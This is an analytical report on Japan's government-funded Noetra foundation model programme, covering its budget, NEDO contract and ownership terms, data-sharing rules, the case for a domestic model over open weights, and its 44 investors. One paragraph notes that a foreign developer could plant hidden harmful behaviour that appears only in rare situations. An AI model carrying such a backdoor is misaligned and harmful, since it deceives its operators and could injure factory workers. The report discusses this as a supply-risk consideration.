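Other GENIAC projects are more cautious. ELEMENTS expects to collect 50,000 company documents and keep 10,000 after screening them and removing secrets. Komatsu separates data that may contain secrets from an anonymised set that outside developers can use. DMG Mori and its partners write that the market alone will not get competitors to combine their data, so the state has to pay for a neutral platform. They had an obvious reason to say so in a project description for a state programme, but the other projects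 also suggest that companies share routine data when someone removes the identifying details and the state supports the work.

One reply to IDC is that the data will stay in Japan. At Noetra's launch, SoftBank's president, Junichi Miyakawa, stressed the secure use of data within the country, according to Japan Industry News. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Japanese factory data a national treasure, and 台灣產經新聞網 reports that companies will be able to train on the data in a closed domestic environment. This would help protect the data from foreign governments and suppliers, but it would not help Fanuc if its main worry is a domestic rival such as Yaskawa.

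Access rules could address concerns about sharing data with domestic rivals. NEDO justifies the programme partly by the need to protect field data, but neither its basic plan nor its summary of the winning proposal sets terms for the investors' data. Noetra could copy rules from the GENIAC projects. At STATION Ai, manufacturers keep the rights to the raw recordings from their factories and agree with the centre on how it may share the processed version. In DMG Mori's project, AIST manages the data as a neutral party, and applicants must pass a check before using the restricted part.

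Such rules control access to files, but a model trained on those files can also leak information, because models can sometimes reproduce parts of their training data. Noetra plans to release its weights within Japan, so a company that isn't allowed to open a rival's files could still learn something from the model. Noetra can reduce the risk by removing details before training, but the data is often valuable because of those details.

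The safest solution is for each company to download Noetra's weights and continue the training on its own premises, so that its data never leave the site. METI's five-layer design already provides for such company models. A server with eight Rubin GPUs has enough memory to run a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, but training all the parameters would take most of a 72-GPU rack. Most companies would therefore have to adapt a smaller version or train only a small set of added parameters.

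Noetra will face competition for these customers. The Tokyo startup Sakana AI has begun work on Sawara, a model for factories and government that customers can run on their own premises, according to Faisal (2026) in *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model*. The company aims to release a small version in early 2027.

Training on company premises also weakens the argument for Noetra. If the most valuable data never reach Noetra's engineers, the shared model cannot learn from those data. A company that trains on its own premises can also protect its data just as well with an open model from Nvidia or Alibaba. The remaining reasons to choose Noetra would be a secure supply of new versions and whatever its model had learned from the data that companies did share.

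IDC also worries that if each investor wants a model that suits its own products in return for its data, the result could be "optimal for no one". Noetra has good grounds to refuse such requests, because METI's design leaves specialisation to the industry and company models. It also has too few people to grant many of them. The plan for fiscal 2026 is to have about 100 engineers and researchers for model development, according to GENIAC, or just over two per investor.

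IDC suggests judging Noetra's discipline by what it leaves out of its first model. A plain reasoning model with good Japanese would be encouraging, even if its scores were ordinary. Special features for cars, steel and banking would suggest that Noetra's investors were already pushing it toward different goals.

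## What the government pays for, and why

Japan's government has budgeted 387.3 billion yen for Noetra's model in fiscal 2026 and plans to spend up to one trillion yen by March 2031. Most of that trillion depends on budgets that parliament has not yet passed. In return, the state will own most of what Noetra builds with the money, probably including the Rubin machine. The government's best reason for paying is that Japan needs people who can build new models in case foreign developers stop releasing theirs. Its arguments about data protection and energy are weaker, because companies can already run and adapt free foreign models inside Japan.

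### Three sums

| Sum (billion yen) | What it is | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| 387.3 | METI's budget for FRONTia in fiscal 2026 | Budgeted |
| 383.4 | NEDO's ceiling for one proposal in fiscal 2026 | An upper limit; the contract may be for less |
| up to 1,000 | Planned total for fiscal 2026 to 2030 | Depends on four more annual budgets |

NEDO probably keeps the 3.9 billion yen difference between the first two sums to run the programme and to pay for market and technology studies, which it intends to commission separately. Noetra and AIST applied jointly, so they have to share whatever NEDO grants. NEDO has not published the split, and it reserved the right to cut the budget before signing.

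One of METI's slides from April gives the fiscal 2026 budget as 378.299 billion yen. This is most likely a typing error, because swapping two digits gives 387.299 billion, which rounds to the official figure.

The trillion yen is the least certain of the three sums. *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026) reported it as an upper limit and said that funding after the first year depends on progress. NEDO's call for proposals did not set a five-year total, but asked applicants to estimate their own and spread it over the years. If the government does spend the full trillion, about 613 billion yen remains for the last four years, an average of 153 billion a year. That is 40% of the first year's budget, and the drop makes sense for a project that has to buy a large computer early.

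On 20 August 2026, Jiji Press's *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget* reported that METI would request 7,726.8 billion yen for fiscal 2027. More than half of this, 4,525 billion yen, falls under a new quota that has no preset ceiling and includes AI and semiconductors. The Star's *Ministry seeks unprecedented US$49bil budget* (2026) put the request that METI submitted on 31 August at 7.8 trillion yen. Neither report gives an amount for FRONTia. The cabinet usually approves the draft budget in late December, so the programme's second-year funding was still undecided at the beginning of December.

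The political conditions for further funding are good. In July the government approved a strategy for 370 trillion yen of public and private investment through fiscal 2040 and loosened its long-standing spending limits to help pay for it (Li, 2026, *Japan loosens fiscal reins for JPY370 trillion AI, semiconductor strategy*). If FRONTia received 153 billion yen in fiscal 2027, that would be only about 3% of METI's new quota. However, METI's request is a record partly because it includes costs the ministry would normally have requested later. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants to stop relying on supplementary budgets, which parliament passes during the year.

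FRONTia accounts for 77% of the 502.7 billion yen that the government budgeted for AI in fiscal 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*. The total a year earlier was 196.9 billion yen, including money added to existing funds. Without FRONTia, the 2026 total would have fallen to 115.4 billion yen. The 2026 budget also includes about 2.5 billion yen for an AI model for scientific research, less than a hundredth of FRONTia's share.

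### Bonds for cutting emissions

Part or all of the money comes from funds raised for climate policy. METI marks FRONTia "GX" in its budget list, short for green transformation, the government's name for cutting emissions while helping industry grow. The state sells GX bonds to finance this policy and intends to repay them from future carbon-pricing revenue. Mizota (2026), presenting Climate Integrate's *Japan's Spending Plan for Climate and Energy 2026* (2026), says the state plans to raise 20 trillion yen from the bonds over ten years from fiscal 2023. The government hopes this will attract 130 trillion yen of private investment.

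METI has not published how much of FRONTia the bonds pay for. When only part of a programme counts as GX, the ministry often gives the amount. In the supplementary budget for its chip and communications research, for instance, 80.2 of 153.7 billion yen is GX money. The ministry labels FRONTia as GX without giving an amount, which suggests that the whole 387.3 billion yen counts.

The original source of FRONTia's money is less clear from the accounts. The project is funded from a special account for chips and AI, which has its own income and is separate from the general budget. METI's revenue estimate lists the state's investment and loan account, ordinary energy funds and GX funds as sources for this account, so METI could draw on all three for FRONTia. Mizota also found a growing gap between planned GX spending and what the government raises from its labelled climate bonds. Annual sales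 of these bonds have fallen from 1.6 trillion to 1 trillion yen, so other money has to cover the gap, at least for a time.

FRONTia is large for a climate programme. Its funding is more than nine times the 41.7 billion yen that the fiscal 2026 budget provides for converting steel, chemical and similar plants to cleaner processes. In METI's summary, all GX spending other than AI and chips totals 661.1 billion yen. The government therefore needs a convincing argument that Noetra's model will reduce emissions.

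### What the contract covers

The 387.3 billion yen is legally payment for commissioned research, which the state funds in full, although Jiji Press described it as aid. Under the GENIAC programme, by contrast, METI planned to cover half of the eligible costs for large companies and two thirds for smaller ones. If Noetra received a 50% subsidy for a project costing 383.4 billion yen, its owners would have to provide the other 191.7 billion.

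In May 2026 NEDO issued special contract terms for FRONTia that list the costs it will pay. These costs include buildings and electrical work, machines that Noetra buys or rents, maintenance, electricity, travel and outside contractors. Fees for using other companies' computers also qualify, so NEDO can pay for the GPUs that Noetra needs before June 2028.

NEDO normally pays researchers' wages at standard rates. For people who earn more than the top rate, it can use their actual salary instead, which should help a company that has to compete for AI engineers. Many of Noetra's engineers are seconded from its investors, and the terms cover seconded staff, so the state may pay the wages of people who remain employees of SoftBank or NEC.

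The list has no item for profit, but Noetra can charge overhead, normally 10% of its direct costs. Small companies can charge 20%, but NEDO excludes those it treats as part of a large company, probably including Noetra. The 10% applies to machines as well as wages, so if Noetra spent 300 billion yen on buildings and GPUs, the normal rate would add 30 billion yen. That is 300 million yen for each of the roughly 100 engineers and researchers it plans to have in fiscal 2026. Managing a large construction project surely doesn't cost that much. The terms allow for a lower rate, and NEDO has good reason to insist on one.

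NEDO also says Noetra should normally keep subcontracts and joint work below half of the contract's value. This prevents Noetra from passing most of the money to its shareholders as research contracts, but not from buying equipment from them or renting their computers.

NEDO planned to sign the contract in late August 2026, but no confirmation of the signing was widely known by early December. NEDO sometimes discloses contract amounts on request, so the actual sum may become public.

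The first contract runs until March 2028, although the fiscal 2026 budget covers only the year to March 2027. METI gives the money to NEDO as a grant, and NEDO then commissions the work. This probably allows Noetra to spend the first budget over the full contract period of about 19 months. Otherwise it would have had to spend up to 383.4 billion yen in seven months, before construction of its computer had begun.

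Even a 19-month contract may be too short to cover the Rubin machine. NEDO generally accepts only costs that Noetra both incurs and pays during the contract period. Construction should begin in April 2027, and the machine should open three months after the first contract ends. To charge the GPUs to that contract, Noetra would have to receive and pay for them within the first 12 months of construction. Any payments after March 2028 would depend on the next contract, and so on the reviewers' decision.

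The state also carries the risk of failure. NEDO can stop the project if the model is poor, and it can reclaim money that Noetra misuses. But if a training run fails and Noetra used the money properly, the run counts as an ordinary research cost.

### Who owns the computer and the model

NEDO will own any equipment that Noetra buys or builds with programme money if it costs at least 500,000 yen and has a legal service life of a year or more. Nvidia's racks cost far more than 500,000 yen, so the rule supports the statement by SoftBank's president, Junichi Miyakawa, that the 27,500 GPUs will become part of government-owned infrastructure. If Noetra failed, its creditors would have no claim on the GPUs. The rule would not apply if the investors paid for the GPUs or Noetra leased them.

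NEDO has not yet decided what will happen to the computer after March 2031 and will discuss this with its contractors during the programme. The machine should be less than three years old by that date, so whoever receives it will get a working computer that taxpayers have paid for. If NEDO sells it to Noetra or one of its shareholders, the price will determine how much of the public money NEDO recovers.

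MLex's *Japan launches advanced AI model project for physical AI* (2026) describes Noetra and AIST as two research teams. NEDO distinguishes between them, with Noetra working on what GENIAC calls the Development Track and AIST leading the Exploratory Track.

| | Noetra's part | AIST's part |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment costing 500,000 yen or more | NEDO owns it | AIST normally owns it |
| Patents and know-how | Pass to NEDO | AIST can normally keep them |
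| Software and databases | Pass to NEDO | AIST can normally keep them |
| Exclusive use | Noetra, or a company it names, can apply for about five years | NEDO's general rules apply |

Companies that do research for the Japanese state can usually keep the resulting patents, under a rule modelled on the American Bayh-Dole Act. The idea is that inventors are more likely to use inventions they own. NEDO has suspended this rule for Noetra's part because it wants the model to serve companies throughout Japan as a kind of infrastructure and does not want one business to monopolise it. Noetra has to apply for patents in its own name and then transfer them to NEDO free of charge, while NEDO pays the application costs. For AIST's part, NEDO changed only the rules on costs and kept the usual ownership rules so that the many researchers involved could use their results quickly.

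Under the special terms, Noetra can still apply for a licence to use what it has transferred, and NEDO has to grant it if the plan benefits the economy and Noetra can carry it out. Noetra can also apply for a priority right, which is an exclusive licence. It normally lasts up to five years, but NEDO can extend it if the holder needs longer to recover its investment. During that time, NEDO gives no one else a new licence.

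Noetra can name another company to receive the priority right, so SoftBank, for instance, could hold an exclusive licence for a training method that the state paid for and owns. NEDO can refuse such a request if it gives reasons, and how often it does so will show whether it takes the idea of shared infrastructure seriously.

The trained weights matter most to Japanese companies, but NEDO's special terms do not mention them by name. Because weights are numbers calculated by a program, it is unclear whether copyright protects them. NEDO could instead designate them as know-how, in which case they would also pass to NEDO. In practice the programme relies on a separate commitment to make the weights widely available to Japanese developers, with at least one model a year. According to NEDO's summary of the winning proposal, the effort to publish results is to continue after the programme ends.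 The summary does not specify a price or a licence. Noetra will have trouble keeping the weights in Japan once thousands of people can download them.

### Reviews and targets

Noetra has to report to METI and NEDO every quarter to catch problems early and adjust the plan to new technology. Funding depends on a separate review, the stage gate. NEDO describes it as yearly, while METI plans an assessment every six months, one before it requests the next budget and one before it releases the funds. The two descriptions are consistent if both assessments are part of the same annual decision. METI intends to publish the results without the confidential parts.

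The first round came too early to be a real test. METI submitted its fiscal 2027 request two months after NEDO chose Noetra, and about when NEDO and Noetra were due to sign the contract, so Noetra can't have had many results to show. The assessment before the release of the fiscal 2027 money will be more informative, though the first model may not be finished by then either.

The reviewers will test the models whose weights Noetra releases and compare progress with developments in Japan and abroad. They can change the targets or recommend stopping. METI also runs a governing board, whose conclusions influence the goals. Adjustable goals are useful in a field that changes every few months, but they create a conflict of interest because METI launched the project, wants it to succeed, and has a say in what counts as success.

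Some of METI's targets have little to do with the quality of the model. METI wants joint research under the programme to produce 30 papers at leading AI and robotics conferences in fiscal 2026, and 60 in fiscal 2028. The first target is ambitious for a contract that was due to start in late August, since writing a paper and getting it accepted usually takes months. METI also tracks how much of their own money the participants invest, but has not set a target for this. For 2040 it hopes that Japanese companies will have more than 30% of the world market for AI robots, worth about 20 trillion yen. Many other things affect that share, so nobody will be able to tell how much Noetra contributed.

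The 80% adoption target for fiscal 2030 is more useful, although METI can partly meet it through grant conditions. A fairer test would be how many companies choose the model when no grant depends on it.

### Field data and the open-weight alternative

NEDO and METI both conclude that Japan needs a domestic model to use its field data safely. In *第1回AI・半導体WG 事務局説明資料* (2026), the Cabinet Office and METI argue that AI developers used to compete by training on ever more web data, but now compete increasingly on how well they use field data in particular industries.

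The problem with NEDO's conclusion is that a company can protect its data without a Japanese model, as long as it controls the computer. It can download an open-weight model from a Chinese or American developer, run it on an offline machine in Japan and train it further on confidential records without the developer seeing them. NEDO itself supports such a project, Asilla's security-camera model based on Qwen3.5. The smaller of its two versions, with 4 billion parameters, is to run on local servers.

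Adapting a model also takes much less computation than pretraining one. Training a model of Kimi K2's size on another trillion tokens requires about a fifteenth of the computation used to pretrain Kimi K2. At one frame per second, all the recordings from GENIAC's nine data projects whose lengths are given in hours come to only a few per cent of a trillion tokens, so a company or a state institute could add them to an existing model with little computation.

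If the competition is moving from scale to field data, the government's own analysis supports spending more on data and less on a very large general model. A programme could collect factory records, adapt the best open model every year and give the result to Japanese companies. It would not need to reproduce abilities that are already free. METI is in effect paying to reproduce them, since its first target for Noetra is a model about as good as the open ones that Japanese companies use.

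METI replies that physical AI has to handle measurements, such as heat and wear, that existing models have hardly been trained on. Further training can teach a model new facts and skills quite easily, but it is harder to add a kind of input the model was not designed for. Moonshot mixed images into the pretraining of Kimi K2.5 from early on, which suggests that at least one leading developer sees an advantage in training on different kinds of data together. If the same holds for sensor readings, a model trained on them from the start could be better than one adapted later.

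This reply supports the third stage of Noetra's plan much better than the first. Nobody has yet shown that a general model with sensor data in its pretraining beats a good open model adapted to the same data. NEDO could test this by giving both models the same factory records and comparing their results on tasks such as predicting when a machine will fail. It could do so with small models, long before Noetra trains the final one. If the adapted model did as well, the data would not be a reason to train a model from scratch.

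Another reason to be wary of foreign weights is that a developer could train a model to behave badly in rare situations, and the user might not discover this by testing. In a factory, such a fault could injure someone. A domestic developer that knows its own training data can rule out more of these problems. But Noetra may use synthetic data from other models, which it would have to check as carefully as foreign weights.

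### A supply that could stop

NEDO worries that Japanese developers depend on foreign companies for their base models, because changes in those companies' business strategies or in their home countries could affect what Japan gets. NEDO also points out that countries sometimes apply trade controls beyond their own borders, which could determine whether a general model has a market.

The provider of a paid service such as ChatGPT can raise the price or close the account. Open weights are much safer, because Alibaba cannot delete a copy of Qwen from a server in Osaka, and a production line that uses the model will keep running. Japan also has several sources of open weights, including Chinese, American and Korean developers, and they are unlikely to all stop releasing weights at the same time.

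However, a saved copy does not improve, and AI is advancing so quickly that a company that could not replace its model for three years would probably fall well behind competitors abroad. Open-weight developers release their models for free because it currently suits them. They could stop, particularly with the strongest models, and no Japanese customer has a contract that would prevent it.

Trade controls are a problem even while the weights remain available. If a major export market banned robots containing a Chinese model, Fanuc would need another model for every robot it sold there, even though the old one still worked. It could switch to an American or Korean model, but the fewer acceptable suppliers there are, the more a Japanese one is worth.

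The supply argument is therefore an argument for insurance, and Japan has to decide how much to buy. A trillion yen over five years is about 1,600 yen per resident a year. That could be a reasonable price for protecting the country's manufacturing industry. But if good foreign weights stay free until 2031, Japan may have paid for a model that most companies could have done without.

Japan could protect itself against an end to open model releases for less money. It could store copies of the best open models, buy enough GPUs to continue their training and employ a team to do it. If releases stopped, the team could start improving the last good version the next day. However, people who have only adapted finished models may not know how to design and pretrain the next generation. NEDO's basic plan gives the development of such skills in Japan as an aim of its AI policy. The need for these skills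 is the strongest argument for building from scratch, because engineers learn pretraining mainly by doing it. It does not by itself justify a trillion-parameter model, since a team could learn most of the work on a smaller one.

The ruling Liberal Democratic Party seems to be moving away from the idea that Japan must own its AI models. Its May 2026 white paper, *AIホワイトペーパー2.0*, called for a shift from "sovereign AI" to "AI sovereignty". The second term would fit a policy of controlling how the country uses AI, whoever developed the model, with a domestic model as one means among several.

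NEDO's summary of the winning proposal also mentions the digital deficit, the difference between what Japan pays other countries for digital services and what it earns from them. Noetra's model could reduce the deficit if companies used it to replace paid foreign services, but not if it replaced models they already use for free. In the short run, the project will send a large amount of money abroad because its GPUs come from Nvidia.

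### Energy-saving models

Japan produces little of its own energy, so NEDO considers efficient AI more urgent there than elsewhere. It fears that if Japanese companies depend on foreign base models, foreign developers will decide how much electricity Japanese AI uses. A developer in a country with cheap power might not care much about saving it.

Developers already have a financial reason to make models efficient, because electricity and GPUs cost them money wherever they are, and an efficient model can serve more customers on the same hardware. DeepSeek has cut the computation its models need for long inputs by almost three quarters, and others have made similar progress. Japanese users get these savings for free when they download the weights. Noetra would have to match them before it saved any energy.

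METI wants AI to help cut emissions in industry, transport and buildings by about 60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2035. This target is also less impressive than it looks, because the ministry calculated it by multiplying Japan's fiscal 2023 emissions in each sector by reduction rates based on work by the International Energy Agency.

| Sector | Emissions in fiscal 2023 (million tonnes) | Assumed reduction through AI | Saving (million tonnes) |
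|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 340 | 9.6% | 33 |
| Transport | 190 | 4.0% | 8 |
| Buildings | 310 | 6.8% | 21 |

This estimate covers AI in general, so a factory that used an adapted Qwen model to control its furnaces would contribute just as much to it as one that used Noetra's. To justify GX money for Noetra, METI would have to estimate the additional savings from having a domestic model, which it has not done.

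Noetra's own emissions would be small compared with METI's target. The Rubin machine would use about 1.2 terawatt-hours a year at full load. At 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, roughly typical of Japan's power supply, that is about half a million tonnes a year. Noetra's model would offset this if it were responsible for 1% of METI's target.

NEDO requires participants to set a target for how much their work will cut emissions and to measure the result. Large emitters must also set a reduction target for their own operations and report their progress. Companies that emitted less than 200,000 tonnes in fiscal 2022 can propose other measures instead. Noetra did not exist in 2022, so it should qualify for the easier rule, even though its computer may emit more than twice that limit.

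A better energy argument, which NEDO makes only indirectly, is that Japanese companies could save a lot of electricity by replacing large general models with small specialised ones trained on synthetic data from Noetra's model. But an open-weight model can also produce such data if its licence permits this, so the argument adds little to the case for building a model from scratch. It does help explain how an AI project qualified for climate money.

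### Who would pay otherwise

Finally, NEDO argues that a competitive model needs so many GPUs that no private company in Japan could afford the initial investment alone. This is one of its reasons for commissioning the research, alongside technical conditions and the aim of building a foundation for industry across Japan.

The initial investment probably doesn't have to be so large. About 390 of SoftBank's newest GPUs could repeat Kimi K2's pretraining in three months, and a company could rent that many without building a data centre. The outlay is large mainly because of the decision to buy 27,500 GPUs. NEDO's argument is also about a single company, whereas Noetra has 44 investors, including some of the largest in Japan.

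A stronger argument for state funding is that competitors would benefit from an open model without paying for it. SoftBank would have little reason to pay for a model if it then had to give the weights to every other developer in Japan. Economists call such a model a public good because many people benefit from it, but no single company can charge enough to cover the cost. If the state wants a model that is open to all Japanese developers, it will have to pay for most of it.

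That justifies public money, but not necessarily paying the full cost. Noetra's shareholders will benefit more from the project than other companies will. Their engineers gain experience at the state's expense, they can influence what Noetra builds, and they may obtain exclusive licences for some of the results. A contract requiring them to cover a fifth of the cost, for example, would give them a reason to object to wasteful spending. METI measures private investment but has not set a target for it, so the companies decide how much of their own money to risk.

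## What the companies and the megabanks contribute

Noetra's shareholders contribute mainly people. Neither Noetra nor its core companies have published how much the shareholders paid for their shares. SoftBank reportedly plans to spend roughly 2 trillion yen on its own data centres, the largest private sum in the news. Some reports add this to the state's trillion yen and describe a 3-trillion-yen AI project, but Noetra cannot spend SoftBank's part.

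Press reports often fail to distinguish between four kinds of contribution. A company that buys new shares in Noetra gives it cash that it doesn't have to repay, and becomes a part owner. A bank loan must be repaid with interest. When SoftBank builds a data centre, it spends money on an asset that it keeps and can rent to anyone. Contributions in kind are resources other than money, such as engineers, factory data and places to test robots.

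| Contribution | Who provides it | Amount made public | What Noetra gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | All 44 investors | None | Cash that it never has to repay |
| Loans | Possibly the megabanks | None | Nothing, unless Noetra is the borrower |
| A company's own assets | SoftBank | About 2 trillion yen, as a plan | Computers that it may be able to rent |
| In kind | Core companies, Preferred Networks and others | About 100 engineers and researchers planned for fiscal 2026 | Skills, data and test sites |

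### From nine companies to 44

In April 2026 The Decoder reported that eight companies had invested alongside SoftBank: NEC, Honda, Sony, Nippon Steel, Kobe Steel and the three megabanks (MUFG Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation and Mizuho Bank). Jiji Press' *SoftBank, Others Set Up New Firm to Develop High-Performance AI* listed only the four core companies as shareholders as of 12 April. The banks and steelmakers may have signed later than the first reports suggested, but all were investors by July.

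Another 35 companies and organisations had joined by 16 July, when Noetra named 42 of its 44 investors. The list includes the four core companies, so Stan's count of 44 investors on top of those four is very unlikely to be right.

| Field | Named investors |
|---|---|
| AI, IT and telecommunications | SoftBank, NEC, Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI Research, Rakuten, Preferred Networks, Sakana AI, Matsuo Institute |
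| Electronics and instruments | Sony, Sharp, Mitsubishi Electric, Toshiba, Oki, Omron, Murata, Shimadzu, Tokyo Electron |
| Robots and machine tools | Fanuc, Yaskawa, Kawasaki Heavy Industries, DMG Mori, Okuma, Yamazaki Mazak |
| Steel, chemicals and medicines | Nippon Steel, JFE Steel, Kobe Steel, Asahi Kasei, Daiichi Sankyo |
| Banks and insurers | MUFG Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation, Mizuho Bank, Nippon Life, Sumitomo Life, Mitsui Sumitomo Insurance |
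| Other industries | Honda, Kajima, Daiwa House, Daikin, JERA, SG Holdings, Toppan |

Many of the newcomers compete with each other or with an earlier investor. JFE competes with Nippon Steel and Kobe Steel, and KDDI Research belongs to one of SoftBank's main mobile rivals. Sakana AI is even building its own model for factories. A small stake is a cheap way for such companies to follow Noetra's work and avoid being left out if it succeeds, so the number of investors is weak evidence of how strongly each one believes in the project.

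Toyota and NTT, Japan's largest carmaker and largest telecommunications company, are not among the 42 named investors. Either could be one of the two unnamed investors, but Noetra would have had good reason to name them.

### What the shares cost and what they buy

Noetra's announcement does not give the company's capital, the size of any stake or the price anyone paid, and none of these figures was widely known by early December 2026. Japan's corporate register would show the capital, but not who owns the shares. The registered capital can also be less than shareholders paid in, because the law lets a company book up to half of that money as reserves.

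Only the investors' rough shares of the company are public. Each core company held more than 10% in April, and in July The Next Web reported that the four together held a majority. If so, the other 40 investors hold less than 1.25% each on average, which fits IDC's description of the stakes as "modest". The amounts invested can't be calculated from these shares without knowing how much the company has raised.

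Accounts also differ on how far SoftBank controls Noetra. The Decoder called the company a "Softbank unit", which would normally mean a subsidiary, but Jiji Press reported that four founders each held more than a tenth of it. In Japan, shareholders with a majority of the votes can elect the directors, and those with more than a third can block a merger or a change to the company's articles. If the reported figures are right, the core companies can do both by voting together. IDC worries that the 44 companies will push the model's development toward different goals. If they do, the smaller ones will have to do it by withholding their data, because they can't outvote the core companies.

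The investors also don't need shares to use the model, since Noetra plans to release its weights within Japan. 快科技's *黄仁勋亲临站台 软银索尼本田等44家日企联手搞AI* (2026), a Chinese report based on Nikkei, adds that the release must comply with Japan's revised foreign exchange and trade law. Shareholders therefore benefit less directly, through the chance to influence priorities, learn early what works and send their own engineers to be trained.

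The size of the market is another reason investors might not want to risk much. DIGITIMES Asia's *Japan forges physical AI alliance to challenge US and China* puts Japan's physical AI market at about $307 million in 2025 and says it could reach $6.76 billion by 2035. At the article's exchange rate, annual sales would grow from about 49 billion yen to just over a trillion. Even if the forecast is right, total sales in 2035 would only roughly equal the planned state budget for the whole programme, and Noetra would earn a small part of them at most. IDC forecasts Japanese sales of humanoid robots at just over 47 billion yen in 2030.

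A company could still profit from a better model through its own products even if Noetra never makes money. Honda might sell more cars, for example, and Fanuc more robots. Such companies have a good reason to take part but little reason to contribute more than the minimum, since they can use the released weights whatever the size of their stake.

Noetra may not need much money from the companies and megabanks while the programme lasts, because the state pays for commissioned research in full. It needs share capital mainly for costs the contract does not cover, such as those from before it began, expenses NEDO rejects, and the company's running costs if the programme stops. A company with little capital could do the research but could not survive for long without state funding.

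### Engineers, computers and test sites

Noetra's research organisation consists mostly of engineers seconded from the core companies and other investors, AIST, Preferred Networks and other organisations that Noetra has not named.

Wages are a small part of the project's cost. If 100 engineers each cost 20 million yen a year, the total would be 2 billion yen, about half a per cent of the programme's first-year budget, and the state may pay that anyway. The greater loss to the companies is the work these engineers would otherwise have done for them. Few engineers in Japan have trained a large model from scratch, so a company that lends its best ones to Noetra may have to delay a project of its own.

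SoftBank and Preferred Networks appear to have made the largest contribution of this kind. Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, previously led SoftBank's Sarashina models. The head of Preferred Networks directs the joint research, and its engineers do much of the work, according to IDC. In April, DIGITIMES Asia had reported that SoftBank and NEC would lead the development. NEC is still a core company, but Preferred Networks, which is not, seems to have more say over how Noetra builds the model, so influence over the research appears to depend more on expertise than on shares.

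IDC is probably too generous in considering the technical side solid because of these appointments. The two teams have experience with models of up to a few hundred billion parameters and with a trillion-parameter trial, but neither has released a model that competes with the best open ones.

Secondment also has drawbacks for Noetra. Secondees eventually return to their employers with what they have learned. This is good for Japanese industry and is much of what the investors get in return, but Noetra has to keep enough secondees to build a new or improved model every year until 2031. An engineer whose career depends on NEC or SoftBank may also find it hard to refuse when that company asks for a feature.

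The core companies have said how they hope to use the knowledge. Sony's chief executive, Hiroki Totoki, mentioned semiconductors as well as entertainment. NEC wants to build specialised models on top of Noetra's, and Honda is interested in vehicles and robots. SiliconANGLE's *Japanese tech giants launch joint venture targeting physical AI for robots* (2026) reported that Honda would be the first to use the model in self-driving vehicles.

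SoftBank's president, Junichi Miyakawa, went further than the others in July and promised to support Noetra by "providing AI infrastructure and other resources". He did not say how much or at what price. A month later he said that SoftBank's data centres would be used mainly for the company's own services, so the promise probably means that Noetra can rent some GPUs. In that case, SoftBank's contribution would be only the discount it gave on its normal price.

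The manufacturers' main contributions are data, which they may be reluctant to share, and what IDC calls proving grounds, which are real workplaces for testing the model. Noetra has no factories, so it cannot find out by itself whether its model can run a welding line or steer a vehicle. Investors such as Kajima and the delivery group SG Holdings could also offer building sites and warehouses. These tests are expensive for the host, which may have to stop production, assign staff to watch the machine and pay for whatever it breaks. IDC points out that they also take a long time where people could get hurt. Neither Noetra nor its investors have yet published a list of sites or a commitment to provide any.

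### The 3-trillion-yen project

The 3 trillion yen figure comes from a December 2025 report in the daily newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun. According to the Daily Star's *Japan plans $19 billion domestic AI project*, the industry ministry, METI, was to provide about 1 trillion yen over five years from fiscal 2026, and SoftBank planned "a separate 2 trillion yen" for new data centres for AI development.

Malay Mail (2025) lost this distinction when it reported on 21 December that Japan would develop a national AI system costing approximately 3 trillion yen. Its source was the Russian news agency Sputnik/RIA Novosti, which had relied on Yomiuri's report of a draft plan. A reader would conclude that the model itself costs three times what the state intends to pay. On the same day, Jiji Press reported only the state's 1 trillion yen, with around 300 billion yen of it in fiscal 2026.

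Yomiuri's report seems to have been accurate. The new company did appear in spring, plans for about 100 engineers, and will use Nvidia chips. Yomiuri also reported that the government was considering special bonds for energy-efficient AI, and METI later labelled the programme as climate spending. The first-year budget was 387.3 billion yen, more than Jiji Press expected. The Daily Star's summary also includes the goal of a trillion parameters, so that target was public four months before Nikkei reported it in April. The second newspaper's report makes the target more credible, unless both newspapers relied on the same draft.

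SoftBank's 2 trillion yen is therefore probably a fair report of what the company intended at the time, though that is less firm than a budget. The Daily Star does not say over how many years SoftBank would spend the money. The sum is also very large for the Japanese market. IDC writes that the programme's first-year budget equals more than half of all spending on AI infrastructure in Japan in 2025, so the market was below 775 billion yen. SoftBank's plan would be more than two and a half times as much, although it presumably includes land and buildings, which IDC may not count. The Sharp plant at Sakai, which cost roughly 100 billion yen, would make up only about 5% of SoftBank's total.

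SoftBank had begun its data centre projects in Hokkaido and at Sakai before Noetra existed, and it has its own commercial plans for them. In March, SoftBank (2026) announced that it wanted to turn from a telecommunications operator into a provider of AI infrastructure, with a GPU cloud as one of the main parts. Reporters probably added the two sums because the sites were also linked to the trillion-parameter model. According to The Daily Star, the two data centres under construction were the first "for the project", and The Decoder reported in April that some of the data processing would take place at Sakai.

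Adding the cost of these data centres to the cost of the model would also count some of the computing twice. Suppose SoftBank spends 100 billion yen on a data centre and Noetra rents a small part of it for 5 billion. The programme pays the rent, so the model has cost the state 5 billion yen and SoftBank nothing. The data centre mostly serves other customers, and the rent helps SoftBank recover what it spent.

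Noetra will mainly depend on the Rubin machine, which is a separate purchase. 快科技, citing Nikkei, reports that the state will pay for the machine's GPUs and put them at a dedicated site in Sakai. If this is right, the private investors will not pay for the most expensive item in the plan, even if it stands close to SoftBank's own data centre.

Some articles also confuse SoftBank, a founder of Noetra, with the far richer SoftBank Group. SiliconANGLE names SoftBank Group as a founder and contrasts the venture with the $40 billion funding round that the group led for OpenAI. A subsidiary of SoftBank Group was SoftBank's largest shareholder in March 2024, with 40.41%, according to SoftBank's *General Stock Information*. Other investors owned the remaining 60% or so, and neither they nor Noetra have a claim on SoftBank Group's holdings in OpenAI.

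### What the megabanks gain

The three megabanks can take part as shareholders in Noetra and as lenders, but only the shareholdings are confirmed. The size of their stakes is unpublished. Japanese law normally limits a bank to 5% of the votes in a company outside the financial sector, so the three banks together could hold at most 15% unless an exception applies, such as one of those for young companies.

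These shares are unlikely to earn the banks much under NEDO's contract terms. The banks would make money only if Noetra found a profitable line of business by the end of the programme, perhaps in adapting the model for individual companies.

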